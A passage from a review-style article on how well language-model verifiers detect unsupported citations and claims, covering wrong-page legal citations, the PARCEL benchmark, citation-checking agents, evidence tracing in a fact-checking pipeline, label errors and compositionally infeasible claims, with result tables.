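One passage cites *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* for the rule that courts must analyze statements in context. The rule is on page 364, but the altered citation gives page 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a sentence about weighing a misrepresentation in context, as if it were on page 371. A lawyer reading that rationale would have had little reason to check the page.

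Verma attributes this to topical matching. Pages from one case usually deal with the same dispute, and often the same statute, and the model treats that overlap as enough support. It can make the same mistake with a different case. One brief quotes *Wesberry v. Sanders* on the courts' power to review congressional districts. The random replacement was *Bartlett v. Strickland*, which also concerns voting and redistricting, and the model accepted it although the quotation isn't in that case.

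Topical matching explains why a model might accept a wrong page, but not where the invented text comes from. Some of it may come from memory. In another example, GPT-5 received the wrong page of *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* and wrote that the page contained the words "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement". Those words appear in the opinion, but not on that page. GPT-5 may have learned the opinion in training, recognized the case from the citation, and reproduced the words from memory as if they were on the page.

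The experiment can't show whether the models accept a wrong page because its topic matches or because they have memorized the case, since every wrong page comes from a case that may have been in the models' training data. Better examples of near misses might help with topical matching, but a model that relies on memory needs to learn to ignore what it has memorized. Repeating the test on opinions published after the models were trained would help show which problem is larger.

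### Telling the verifier to check the page

Verma next wrote a "page-grounded" prompt aimed at these errors. It keeps the original instructions and adds four more:

1. If the paragraph quotes the case, check that the quoted words appear in the supplied text, and reject the citation if they don't.
2. Judge the supplied page, not the case in general.
3. Accept the citation only if the page supports the specific claim, not if it merely discusses the same area of law.
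4. Don't write that the page "expressly states" something unless those words, or a close paraphrase, are there.

The prompt also includes an example of a wrong page from the right case. The example matches a test citation that GPT-5 had got wrong, but one item can't account for the size of the gains.

Recall on wrong pages rose for every configuration, by 10 to 28 points on opinions and by 7 to 36 points on briefs. False rejections also rose for every configuration, by 1 to 25 points. These are some of the results for opinions, in percent:

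| Model | Wrong page caught, before | After | False rejections, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 51.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 67.7 | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning) | 59.8 | 73.2 | 13.1 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 | 66.2 | 11.2 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 | 77.9 | 11.9 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.5 | 82.6 | 43.7 | 64.2 |

The new prompt adds far more false alarms for some models than for others. In the imagined set of 1,000 citations, Opus 4.6 would find seven or eight more of the 50 wrong pages and flag about 10 more sound citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash would find nine more wrong pages but flag about 233 more sound citations, which would make it much less useful.

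Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more skeptical overall, not more selective. That seems right for Gemini 2.5 Flash but perhaps too harsh for Opus 4.6. However, we would need full ROC curves to distinguish a stricter threshold from better discrimination, and there are only two points per model.

The new prompt also did more than make the models search for quotations. GPT-5's recall rose by 14.1 points on citations with a verbatim quotation and by 10.5 points on those without one. A developer could check the quotations with an ordinary text search, which never returns a match that isn't in the text. But lawyers often alter quotations with brackets and ellipses, so an exact-match search would reject sound citations, as the literal rule did with financial reports.

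### PARCEL and its altered claims

Results on a seemingly similar task look far better. PARCEL, the benchmark in *When Citations Mislead?*, tests verifiers on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was 97% accurate. Kimi K2 Thinking reached 95%, GLM-4.7 94%, Qwen3-235B 93%, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b 90%, and Llama 3.3 70B 81%.

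The claims imitate explanatory parentheticals, which are short notes after a citation that tell the reader what the case decided. An example is "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". The researchers built the claims in three steps:

1. Gemini 3 Flash extracted more than 700 parentheticals from 85 real briefs. After removing direct quotations and claims that needed only simple factual matching, the researchers had 180 to use as models of style.
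2. A language model read 85 court decisions and wrote up to 10 supported claims about each, for a total of 849.
3. With the full decision in front of it, the model altered these claims to produce refuted claims and "not found" claims, which are PARCEL's version of NEI.

Refuted claims are about twice as common as supported or not-found ones. A verifier receives the whole decision and one claim, and assigns one of the three labels. The table shows accuracy for each kind of alteration.

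| Alteration | What changes | Correct label | Average accuracy | Range over seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope contradiction | A condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Refuted | 0.97 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Logic reversal | The outcome, such as "affirmed" to "reversed" | Refuted | 0.96 | 0.91–0.99 |
| Entity swap | A person or statute, replaced with another from the same decision | Refuted | 0.91 | 0.80–0.98 |
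| Authority swap | The majority's holding, credited to a dissent, or the reverse | Refuted | 0.86 | 0.77–0.98 |
| Missing detail | A plausible procedural fact, added although the decision omits it | Not found | 0.81 | 0.45–0.97 |
| Unaddressed argument | A statement that the court declined to address an argument that nobody had raised in the decision | Not found | 0.80 | 0.66–0.93 |
| Invented precedent | A relevant precedent, added although the decision does not cite it | Not found | 0.72 | 0.24–0.95 |

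Across the models, missing support was harder to detect than contradiction, but the gap varied widely. GLM-4.7 accepted 1.2% of the refuted claims and 9.6% of the not-found ones. Llama accepted 4.4% and 48.8%, a weakness that is hard to see from its overall accuracy of 81%.

Accuracy fell most on invented precedents, but much of that drop came from Llama, which had an accuracy of 0.24. The other six models averaged about 0.83 on invented precedents, almost the same as their 0.84 on unaddressed arguments, so these results don't show that invented precedents are a special problem for verifiers in general.

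There are also reasons to be cautious about the 97%. Each claim's label comes from the instructions for altering it, and the paper reports no human check of the labels. Gemini 3 Flash extracted the original parentheticals and apparently wrote the test claims too, which may have given it an advantage.

*When Citations Mislead?* recommends combining several models, because only eight claims were misjudged by all seven. A majority vote might not help much, though. On 158 claims, or 4.65% of the total, at least four of the seven models were wrong, so the vote could be wrong on nearly all of these, while Gemini 3 Flash alone was wrong on only about 3% of claims.

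### Why PARCEL looks so much easier

The choice of models doesn't explain the gap between the two studies, so the tasks must differ in ways that affect the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both, and it accepted 11.7% of PARCEL's not-found claims but 40.8% of the wrong-page citations in opinions.

PARCEL's evidence often includes the correct version of an unsupported claim. About two-thirds of its unsupported claims contradict the decision, and the verifier has the entire decision. If an entity swap changes a defendant's name, the right name is somewhere in the text. A wrong page, by contrast, usually contains nothing that conflicts with the lawyer's claim, so the verifier has to detect that support is missing.

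This can't be the full explanation, because PARCEL's not-found claims also lack a contradicting passage. Whether the claim is true probably matters more. A language model made up the added details in PARCEL, so neither the decision nor general legal knowledge is likely to confirm them. Verma kept the lawyers' and judges' words and changed only the page number. Those claims are normally true, and the cited case supports them on a different page, so anything a model has learned about the case is a reason to accept the citation.

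PARCEL has a few claims of this kind, and they were among its hardest. One describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gives only the number of the traffic law that the defendant violated, which covers that offense. Models often called the claim supported, and it was among the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong. The label is debatable, since a lawyer who knows the statute would probably accept the claim, but the label fits the strict definition of support.

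Another difference is that PARCEL presents one short claim at a time, while Verma's test gives the verifier a full paragraph, sometimes with several claims and citations. The verifier has to work out which claim the tagged citation is meant to support before it can judge the evidence. Neither study measured how much this adds to the difficulty.

PARCEL could not detect wrong-page citations. Its verifiers read the whole decision, which includes the right page, so "supported" would be the correct answer even when the citation gives the wrong page. A high score on PARCEL is therefore little help to a developer who wants to check page references.

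### Agents that look up the opinion themselves

In practice, a verifier may also have to find the cited page. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether agents could find errors planted in excerpts from federal appeals briefs. Agents are models that can take a series of actions, such as searching a legal database and reading the results. To make the wrong-page errors, the researchers changed the page number to an earlier page of the same opinion.

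| Agent | Wrong case name caught | Altered or false holding caught | Wrong page caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 83.2% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.5% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 60.3% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.8% | 66.4% | 3.6% |

Wrong pages were the hardest of these errors for every agent except Qwen3.6-27B, which did slightly worse on altered or false holdings. Part of the reason is that the official page numbers of many opinions are available only in Westlaw and LexisNexis, which charge for access. Of the opinions that the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. Without page numbers, an agent can't check whether a passage is on the cited page. Verma's models didn't have this problem because they received the text of the page directly.

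The 3.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 therefore doesn't mean it judges a page worse than Opus 4.6 did in Verma's test. Opus 4.8 also ran in different software from the other agents and raised fewer flags. Across all types of error, 76.1% of its flags were correct, compared with 40.8% for GPT-5. Only about 50 of the test citations had a wrong page, so the rates are imprecise.

Verma didn't test some of the strongest models now available, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon. On October 13, they ranked first (88.56%) and third (88.30%) on the leaderboard for legal reasoning in Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026). These scores are a poor guide to how the two models would handle wrong-page citations. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.40% on the same leaderboard, yet it accepted 44% of the wrong-page citations in court opinions.

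## Tracing wrong verdicts in a fact-checking pipeline

A verifier that searches for its own evidence can fail to retrieve what it needs, as the legal agents did when they retrieved opinions without page numbers, or it can find the right passage and misjudge it. Both faults lower accuracy in the same way, but the first requires better search, while the second requires better judgment of the evidence, which training on hard negatives is meant to improve.

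*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* uses an evidence trace to separate these faults. The researchers saved the passages that the pipeline held at each stage and compared them with the passages human annotators had used to label the claim. If the annotators' evidence never reached the verifier, the trace shows where it was lost. If all of it arrived and the verdict was still wrong, the fault probably lies in the verifier's judgement or a later step.

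### From the evidence store to the verdict

The pipeline handles each claim in four steps:

1. A search returns up to 40 candidate passages. The main configuration searches once, with the claim as the query, and combines keyword matching with a comparison of meanings.
2. A ranking model orders the candidates, and the program keeps at most eight of them.
3. The judge, a version of the language model Qwen 3.5 with nine billion parameters, reads the claim and these passages. It returns a verdict, and states for each passage whether it supports or refutes the claim and with what confidence.
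4. The program applies four validation rules to this reply. If the verdict fails one, the program replaces it with NEI.

One FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday does honour them. The judge's written reasoning and its label for the passage both indicated that the claim was refuted, but its verdict field contained "supported". A validation rule caught the mismatch and changed the verdict to NEI (not enough information), so the final answer was wrong even though the search had found the right evidence.

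The 293 test claims consist of 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. FEVER 2.0 contains claims that people wrote to fool fact-checking systems, and AVeriTeC contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. To test judgement separately from search, the researchers first made the search almost trivial by building small stores that held only the annotators' evidence. FEVER had a store of 46 passages, FEVER 2.0 had one of 52, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own. The judge then received all the evidence for a claim in 226 of the 228 cases where annotators had recorded any.

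### Errors with all the evidence present

The main configuration was wrong on 78 of the 293 claims. Sixteen of these were Wikipedia claims labeled NEI, which have no annotated evidence to trace. The table shows where the pipeline failed on the other 62. It also covers the 90 comparable errors that occurred when the researchers replaced the small stores with all of Wikipedia and large collections of archived web pages.

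| What the trace showed | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the store | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the store, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence found, but dropped before judgement | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure, such as a malformed reply | 4 | 2 |
| All the evidence present, but the wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The 56 errors in the small stores are clearly not retrieval faults. But retrieval faults were nearly impossible in those stores, so the count can't show how common judgement faults are in practice. With the full stores, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending on the dataset, and most errors occurred when some of the evidence was missing. The figure of 20 is less certain than the 56 because, for AVeriTeC, the trace could confirm only that the cited pages had arrived, not that the judge received the relevant passage.

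A developer without annotated evidence can run a cruder test by giving the verifier the whole document. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, did this for claims about scientific papers. One of their test sets has 500 claims taken directly from the papers, so the right verdict is always "supported". The model o4-mini gave that verdict for 81.8% to 90.4% of the claims when it received retrieved passages, depending on the search method, and for 86.6% when it received the full paper. Better retrieval helped, but many false rejections remained even with the full paper. Long documents may cause their own errors, so a failure on the full text doesn't prove that the verifier would misjudge the right passage if given only that passage.

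### When the store holds related evidence

The 65 Wikipedia claims labeled NEI contributed no passages to the small stores. For 39 of them, the store held nothing on the subject. The other 26 were variants of claims whose evidence was in the store, so the judge could receive sentences on the right topic that didn't settle the claim. The pipeline was wrong on 15 of these 26 and on one of the 39.

The group of 39 contained only easy negatives, and the judge nearly always recognized that the evidence was insufficient. Related sentences were much harder. An example would be using the passage about Anna Lindqvist's doctorate to check a claim about her birthplace. The combined error rate of 25% (16 of 65) describes neither group well. A test set of mostly easy negatives could therefore make a verifier look safe even if it often reaches unjustified verdicts on related evidence.

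The two groups contain different claims, and several of the 26 may be variants of one another, so this comparison is not a controlled experiment. The full Wikipedia store allows a check on the same claims because it holds pages on the subjects of all 65. With that store, the errors rose from 16 to 51, and 48 of the 51 were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". The researchers didn't check whether the pipeline had found evidence that settled some of these claims, so a few of the 48 verdicts could be right and the labels wrong.

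Among these errors, only the wrong verdicts of "supported" are false acceptances. Of the 16 errors in the small stores, 15 were wrong verdicts of "supported" or "refuted", which the paper's discussion counts together, and one was a technical failure that could belong to either group. Of all 78 errors, 34 were NEI verdicts on claims the annotators considered supported or refuted, and five were technical failures, so at most 39 can be false acceptances.

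The judge had all the annotated evidence in 33 of the 34 cases where it wrongly answered NEI. Of these 33 claims, 26 were refuted, so NEI was the wrong label but would count as correct in a two-way scheme that only separates supported claims from unsupported ones. The other seven were supported claims that the judge wrongly rejected.

The judge chose NEI in 15 of the 33 cases, and the validation rules imposed it in the other 18. Some of the judge's choices are defensible. For example, the annotators took a description of *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction to mean that the film isn't horror. The judge did not accept that inference, and a film can be both.

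### Four rules after the verdict

The validation rules are meant to prevent verdicts that the judge can't trace to a passage:

- Stance alignment: a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge marked the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or higher.
- Coverage: a verdict of "supported" needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- Conflict declaration: a verdict of "conflicting evidence" needs passages on both sides, and passages on both sides require that verdict.
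- Attribution review: if the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

A change is beneficial if it corrects a wrong verdict, harmful if it replaces a correct one, and neutral if the verdict is wrong before and after.

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Beneficial | Harmful | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
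| Stance alignment | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict declaration | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 5 | 10 | 9 |

The rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 220 to 215, and the attribution review caused most of that drop. Its list of reporting words was crude. For example, the program reviewed the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

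The balance looks different if the only question is whether the evidence supports the claim. All five neutral changes under stance alignment were like the Labor Day case, in which a refuted claim had been labeled "supported". NEI was still the wrong label, but each change prevented a false acceptance. Eight of the ten harmful changes replaced a correct "refuted" with NEI, and the claim is unsupported under either label. The other two were false rejections of supported claims. The rules therefore prevented at least five false acceptances and caused two false rejections, so a developer who mainly wants to avoid false acceptances might reasonably keep them.

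These numbers are small and could easily change. When the researchers ran the main configuration again, the judge received the same requests as before for all 293 claims but gave a different verdict on 20. The researchers had also used all of these claims while developing the system.

The effect of the rules also depends on the model. In a separate test, ten models judged identical passages with the attribution review switched off. The other three rules made 57 harmful changes, 22 beneficial ones and 35 neutral ones. One model lost a net 15 correct verdicts, largely because it often reported low coverage for claims it had judged supported. In 27 of the changed replies, the verdict contradicted every passage that the model had marked with confidence, and in 19 of these the marks agreed with the correct label. The rules could only abstain, but a rule that took the verdict from the marks would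 have corrected those 19 answers.

A similar policy did much worse in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), which paired a language model with a smaller model trained to classify whether one text follows from another. The system returned NEI whenever the two disagreed. With three language models, this corrected 11, 29 and 77 wrong verdicts but overrode 133, 145 and 178 correct ones. This is partly because every claim from SciFact, one of the test datasets, is labeled as supported or contradicted, so NEI is always wrong for those claims.

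### How to analyse false acceptances

An evidence trace shows at which stage an error arose, but not why the verifier accepted the evidence. Finding the reason takes four further steps:

1. Draw a random sample of accepted claims and read each one against its evidence. A sample of only those claims on which two verifiers disagree would miss the errors they share.
2. Have two people recheck the label of each apparent false acceptance without seeing the verifier's verdict or reasoning. Set the ambiguous cases aside.
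3. Sort the confirmed errors by cause: wrong entity, evidence silent on the point, partial support, or word overlap.
4. Test the suspected cause by changing the evidence while keeping the claim the same.

Repeated claims can distort the counts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 claims that a verifier had refuted and combined the repeats into 160 groups. It put claims with different numbers in separate groups, even when they differed only in a dose or a date.

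The causes in the third step can overlap. Wrong entity, silence and partial support describe how the evidence relates to the claim, while word overlap is a possible reason the verifier accepted it. A passage about a namesake has the wrong entity but usually shares most of its words with the claim, so it's better to record the evidence problem and the suspected reason separately.

It also helps to separate numbers with the wrong source from numbers with none. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labeled 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A simple check for whether a number appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these.

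### ClaimTrace as a worked example

*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* provides error categories to start from. The researchers sorted the errors that the paper's one-billion-parameter verifier, ClaimTrace, made on general, scientific and mathematical claims. ClaimTrace writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

| Category | What goes wrong | Type of error | Reported frequency |
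|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap bias | Accepts a claim because its words match the document | False acceptance | 5.3% of all general examples |
| Insufficient aggregation | Fails to combine facts from several sentences | Either | 4.6% of all general examples; 22.7% of mathematical errors |
| Negation or temporal confusion | Misreads a "not" or the order of events | Either | 32.8% of scientific errors |
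| Overcautiousness | Demands an explicit statement of every part | False rejection | 41.4% of scientific errors; 25.0% of mathematical errors |
| Hallucinated justification | Gives reasons that the document doesn't contain | Either | Not given here |
| Arithmetic reasoning | Sets up a calculation correctly but gets it wrong | Either | 43.2% of mathematical errors |

The percentages for general claims are shares of all examples, while the others are shares of errors, so they aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that fixing word matching would do little for scientific claims, where ClaimTrace was more often too strict. A larger verifier might have a different mix of errors.

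Lexical overlap bias is the only category that consists of false acceptances by definition, but it is too broad to guide the choice of hard negatives. In one example, ClaimTrace accepted a claim that the football manager Roberto Martinez thought his defender should have had a free kick before conceding a penalty. The researchers attribute this to matching surface phrases. That may be right, but a developer can't tell from it whether the document attributed the opinion to someone else, described a different incident or left the point out. Each of these would need a different kind of hard negative.

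The verifier's own reasoning isn't enough to trace a wrong verdict. GPT-5 wrote that pages "expressly state" things they didn't contain, and even a correct verdict can come with faulty reasoning. ClaimTrace correctly accepted the claim that water boils at 100°C based on a document that gives the boiling point as 212°F, but at one point its reasoning equates 100°C with 100°F.

### Changing the evidence to test the cause

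Suppose a verifier accepts the claim "The chemist Anna Lindqvist was born in Bergen" on the strength of the passage about the painter of the same name. It may have missed that they are different people, or it may not have used the name at all. Replacing the passage can distinguish these explanations:

| New evidence | Correct verdict | What the opposite verdict would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "Ingrid Dahl, the nineteenth-century painter, was born in Bergen." | Not supported | The verifier ignores the name |
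| "The chemist Anna Lindqvist took her doctorate in Bergen and has taught there since." | Not supported | The right person and city are enough for it |
| "The bridge reopened in May after two years of repairs." | Not supported | It relies on memory or accepts almost anything |
| "Bergen is the birthplace of Anna Lindqvist, who is known for her work in chemistry." | Supported | It depends on the exact wording, or is simply too strict |

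If the verifier rejects the passage about Ingrid Dahl but accepts the one about the painter Anna Lindqvist, it probably matches the name without checking that the passage is about the right person. The claim is the same in every row, so its plausibility can't explain a change of verdict. The last row is a control, like the harmless swaps in the tests on financial reports, because without it a verifier that rejected everything would pass.

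A single example proves little, especially when identical requests can produce different verdicts. The same test needs many claims, with each version run several times. Repeating the same request changed 7% of the fact-checking pipeline's verdicts, so if a swap also changes 7%, there is no evidence that the swap had an effect.

### Errors in the labels

The main objection to analyzing wrong verdicts is that some of them are correct and the label is wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, ran four language models on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and kept those where at least one model disagreed with the label. Three model-based checks removed cases with incomplete or faulty reasoning, leaving 344 for people to inspect. Of these, 159 were ambiguous, 117 had the wrong label, and the other 68 were model errors.

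At least 9.1% of all examples were ambiguous, and nearly 7% were mislabeled. Ambiguity often came from missing context or background knowledge, such as whether "United" and "Red Devils" meant the same football club. Removing the ambiguous examples and correcting the labels changed the ranking of the nine verifiers. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for verification, fell from second to fifth.

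Correcting the labels matters most for false acceptances. In a dataset of news summaries, the corrections reduced the number of claims labeled unsupported from 47 to 21 and raised the number labeled supported from 47 to 62. Across all the datasets, the number labeled unsupported fell by about a fifth and the number labeled supported rose slightly. Many verdicts that looked like false acceptances must therefore have been correct or at least debatable. But the annotators assessed reasoning that the models had written, which may have made them more likely to accept the models' verdicts. Their initial agreement was also only 52.4%.

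When researchers plant the errors themselves, a judge's correct verdict can be scored as wrong. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, altered one fact in the source passages for each of 300 questions, had models answer from the altered passages, and asked judges to check the answers against the originals. The labels recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted error, so flagging an answer that didn't repeat it counted as a false alarm, even if the answer contained a different error.

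A reviewer examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and found no clear false alarms. In 22, the judge had caught a different, real error, such as crediting a lease-accounting rule to the wrong regulator. Two had wrong labels, and one was unclear. Of the nine apparent false acceptances the reviewer checked, six were real. This difference makes sense because planted errors are known to be wrong, while answers without them can still contain other errors. These are not general error rates, since only one person reviewed a small, targeted sample. Planted negatives also need checking when they are used as training data, because a swap can leave the claim supported.

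Rechecking sometimes shows that the verifier was wrong. In the cardiology audit, 284 of the 606 refuted claims did contradict the guidelines, but 235 were consistent with them. Another 50 were correct according to an outside source and not directly contradicted by the guidelines. Whether those 50 count as errors depends on whether the labels are meant to measure agreement with the source or factual correctness. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that benchmarks specify which.

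### Using a second verifier to recheck

It would be much cheaper to have another model do the rechecking, but verifiers often flag different things. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* ran three of them on 300 citations from AI-written answers: AttrScore, a small model trained to check attribution; DeBERTa, a classifier that tests whether one text follows from another; and GPT-4o. It measured agreement on what to flag as follows:

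agreement on flags = 2 × citations both flag / (citations A flags + citations B flags)

The result is 1 if both verifiers flag the same citations and 0 if they flag none of the same citations. The counts in this table are calculated from the reported rates. The last column shows the highest agreement possible for two verifiers that flag those numbers of citations.

| Pair | Citations flagged | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags | Highest possible |
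|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| DeBERTa and GPT-4o | 53 and 20 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Different thresholds explain much of the disagreement between AttrScore and DeBERTa, because DeBERTa flagged four times as many citations. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations but mostly different ones, so thresholds don't explain their disagreement. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.50 for AttrScore and GPT-4o.

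The verifiers agreed much more on which citations were supported, at 0.90 to 0.96, but largely because they accept nearly everything. Verifiers that flagged the same numbers of citations at random would score about 0.87 to 0.95. Their flags would agree at only about 0.05 to 0.10, so the three verifiers' flags do overlap more than chance would predict. The 300 citations have no human labels, so the study can't show which flags were right. A developer could use a second verifier to decide which citations people should read first, but a citation that both verifiers accept may still be unsupported.

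## Claims of which only the most prominent part is supported

A claim often asserts several things, and evidence for the main one is usually the easiest to find. Two verifiers that check only the main point can both accept the same unsupported claim. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this shortcut with claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. The researchers built each claim so that the evidence supports its most prominent part but contradicts a less prominent one.

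### The strict rule and the shortcut

The strict rule is the definition of support, applied to each part of a claim in turn. Liu and colleagues call it the closed-world assumption, because anything the evidence leaves out counts as unsupported. For a claim with parts c₁, c₂ and so on:

strict rule = accept if, for every part cᵢ, one or more passages together establish cᵢ; otherwise reject

The shortcut, which they call salient-constraint checking, applies the same test to one part only:

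shortcut = accept if a single passage establishes c*; otherwise reject

Here c* is the most prominent part of the claim, the one that the evidence addresses most directly, with no need to combine passages. It is usually the main statement of the sentence. Under a more lenient rule, the open-world assumption, a verifier accepts a claim unless the evidence contradicts some part of it.

Suppose a report on a drug trial contains three sentences. Average blood pressure fell by 8 points across all 200 patients. It fell by 14 points in the 120 patients under 65. It rose by 1 point in the 80 older patients.

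| Claim | Strict rule | Shortcut | Open-world rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure fell by 8 points on average, and younger patients did better than older ones. | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Blood pressure rose by 8 points on average, and younger patients did better than older ones. | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Blood pressure fell by 8 points on average, and younger and older patients did equally well. | Reject | Accept | Reject |
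| Blood pressure fell by 8 points on average, and no patient had serious side effects. | Reject | Accept | Accept |

A verifier that checks only the most prominent part of a claim accepts that both age groups did equally well, because one sentence in the evidence establishes the 8-point fall. To reject the claim, the verifier has to compare the figures for the two groups.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) uses a prompt for GPT-6 Astra that requires support for "every materially important part" of the claim. This wording lets the model decide which parts are material, so a model that counts only the main point could still accept a claim whose other parts are unsupported.

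### Why older benchmarks can't separate the two

Liu and colleagues prove that a benchmark can't distinguish the strict rule from the shortcut if its builders made every false claim by altering the most prominent part of a true one. The proof has two cases:

- **False claims.** The evidence contradicts c* and supports everything else. The strict rule rejects the claim because one part fails, and the shortcut rejects it because that part is c*.
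- **True claims.** The evidence supports every part, including c*, so both rules accept the claim.

A verifier that checks only c* therefore gets the same score as one that checks everything.

The three benchmarks that Liu and colleagues started from roughly fit this condition. For the table claims in *SCITAB*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023) had a language model reverse the meaning of true claims "with minimum edits". For the clinical claims in *NLI4CT*, Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2023) had experts rewrite true statements about breast cancer trials as false ones of similar style and length. For the chart claims in *SciVer*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had annotators insert factual errors into true claims.

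SCITAB and NLI4CT don't fit the proof's assumptions exactly. In a sample of 60 refuted SCITAB claims, 10% were partly right, so the error may have been in a less prominent part. The proof also assumes that a single passage establishes c* in every true claim. But 86% of the SCITAB claims that Lu and colleagues analyzed needed three or more reasoning steps, and an NLI4CT claim has 7.74 relevant pieces of evidence on average. If even the main statement of a true claim depends on several table cells, the strict rule accepts the claim and the shortcut rejects it. The benchmarks can probably separate the two rules slightly using such claims, but we can tell very little about which rule a verifier follows from the number of false claims it catches.

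Other benchmarks rarely require a verifier to combine evidence either. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, which shares two authors with *When Verification Fails*, analyzed about 24,000 reasoning traces from nine datasets. Most of the reasoning consisted of finding a passage that matched the claim. Step-by-step checking appeared in only about 0.9% of examples even in the dataset where it was most common.

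### Compositionally infeasible claims

Liu and colleagues call their new false claims "compositionally infeasible". They used GPT-5-mini to generate them in four steps:

1. From the evidence and a true claim, the model writes five observations, each a fact that appears directly in the evidence.
2. It writes three context statements, which each combine at least two observations, and three interpretations, which each combine at least two context statements.
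3. It alters one context statement or interpretation so that it becomes false, and leaves the observations unchanged.
4. It writes a new claim based on the altered statement.

In one example, a chart plots several models' accuracy at nine noise levels. At one level, a model scores about 0.37 and the baseline about 0.22. The true claim reports this gap, while the false claim adds that the model's advantage is similar across most noise levels. A verifier that checks only the gap at that one level will accept the false claim.

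The generation prompt requires that no single sentence or value refute the claim, but some examples don't meet this requirement. One false claim correctly states that a trial is for women with HER2-positive breast tumors larger than 2 cm, but adds that they are eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". A single line in the eligibility criteria refutes this by restricting the trial to Japanese women. Some of the errors on these claims may therefore come from overlooking a secondary detail.

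One researcher checked all the generated claims by hand and kept 203 of 242 for clinical trials, 200 of 230 for tables and 180 of 213 for charts. Most of the discarded claims were ambiguous, and a smaller number were compatible with the evidence. The researcher could see which statement GPT-5-mini had altered, so the check was not blind, and no one else reviewed the labels.

### How many false claims the models rejected

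The table compares the benchmarks' own false claims ("standard") with the compositionally infeasible ones ("new"). Each figure is the percentage of false claims the model rejected.

| Model | Trials: standard | Trials: new | Tables: standard | Tables: new | Charts: standard | Charts: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 | 88.7 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 | 84.7 | 92.0 | 82.5 | 84.5 | 73.4 |
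| o4-mini | 91.1 | 76.8 | 88.0 | 77.0 | 87.8 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1 | 73.4 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 59.2 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 | 73.9 | 89.0 | 74.0 | 87.3 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 82.3 | 91.5 | 83.5 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 94.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 90.5 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 85.9 |

Every model did worse on the new claims, by an average of about 9 points on trials, 8 on tables and 13 on charts. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest drop, from 87.3% to 60.6% on charts. GPT-5.4 fell only from 94.1% to 88.7% on trials.

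The small drops are uncertain. GPT-5.4's 2-point drop on tables is within sampling error, and about 11 mislabeled claims could account for its whole drop on trials. Labeling errors are much less likely to explain Gemini 3.0 Flash's drop on charts, which corresponds to 48 claims.

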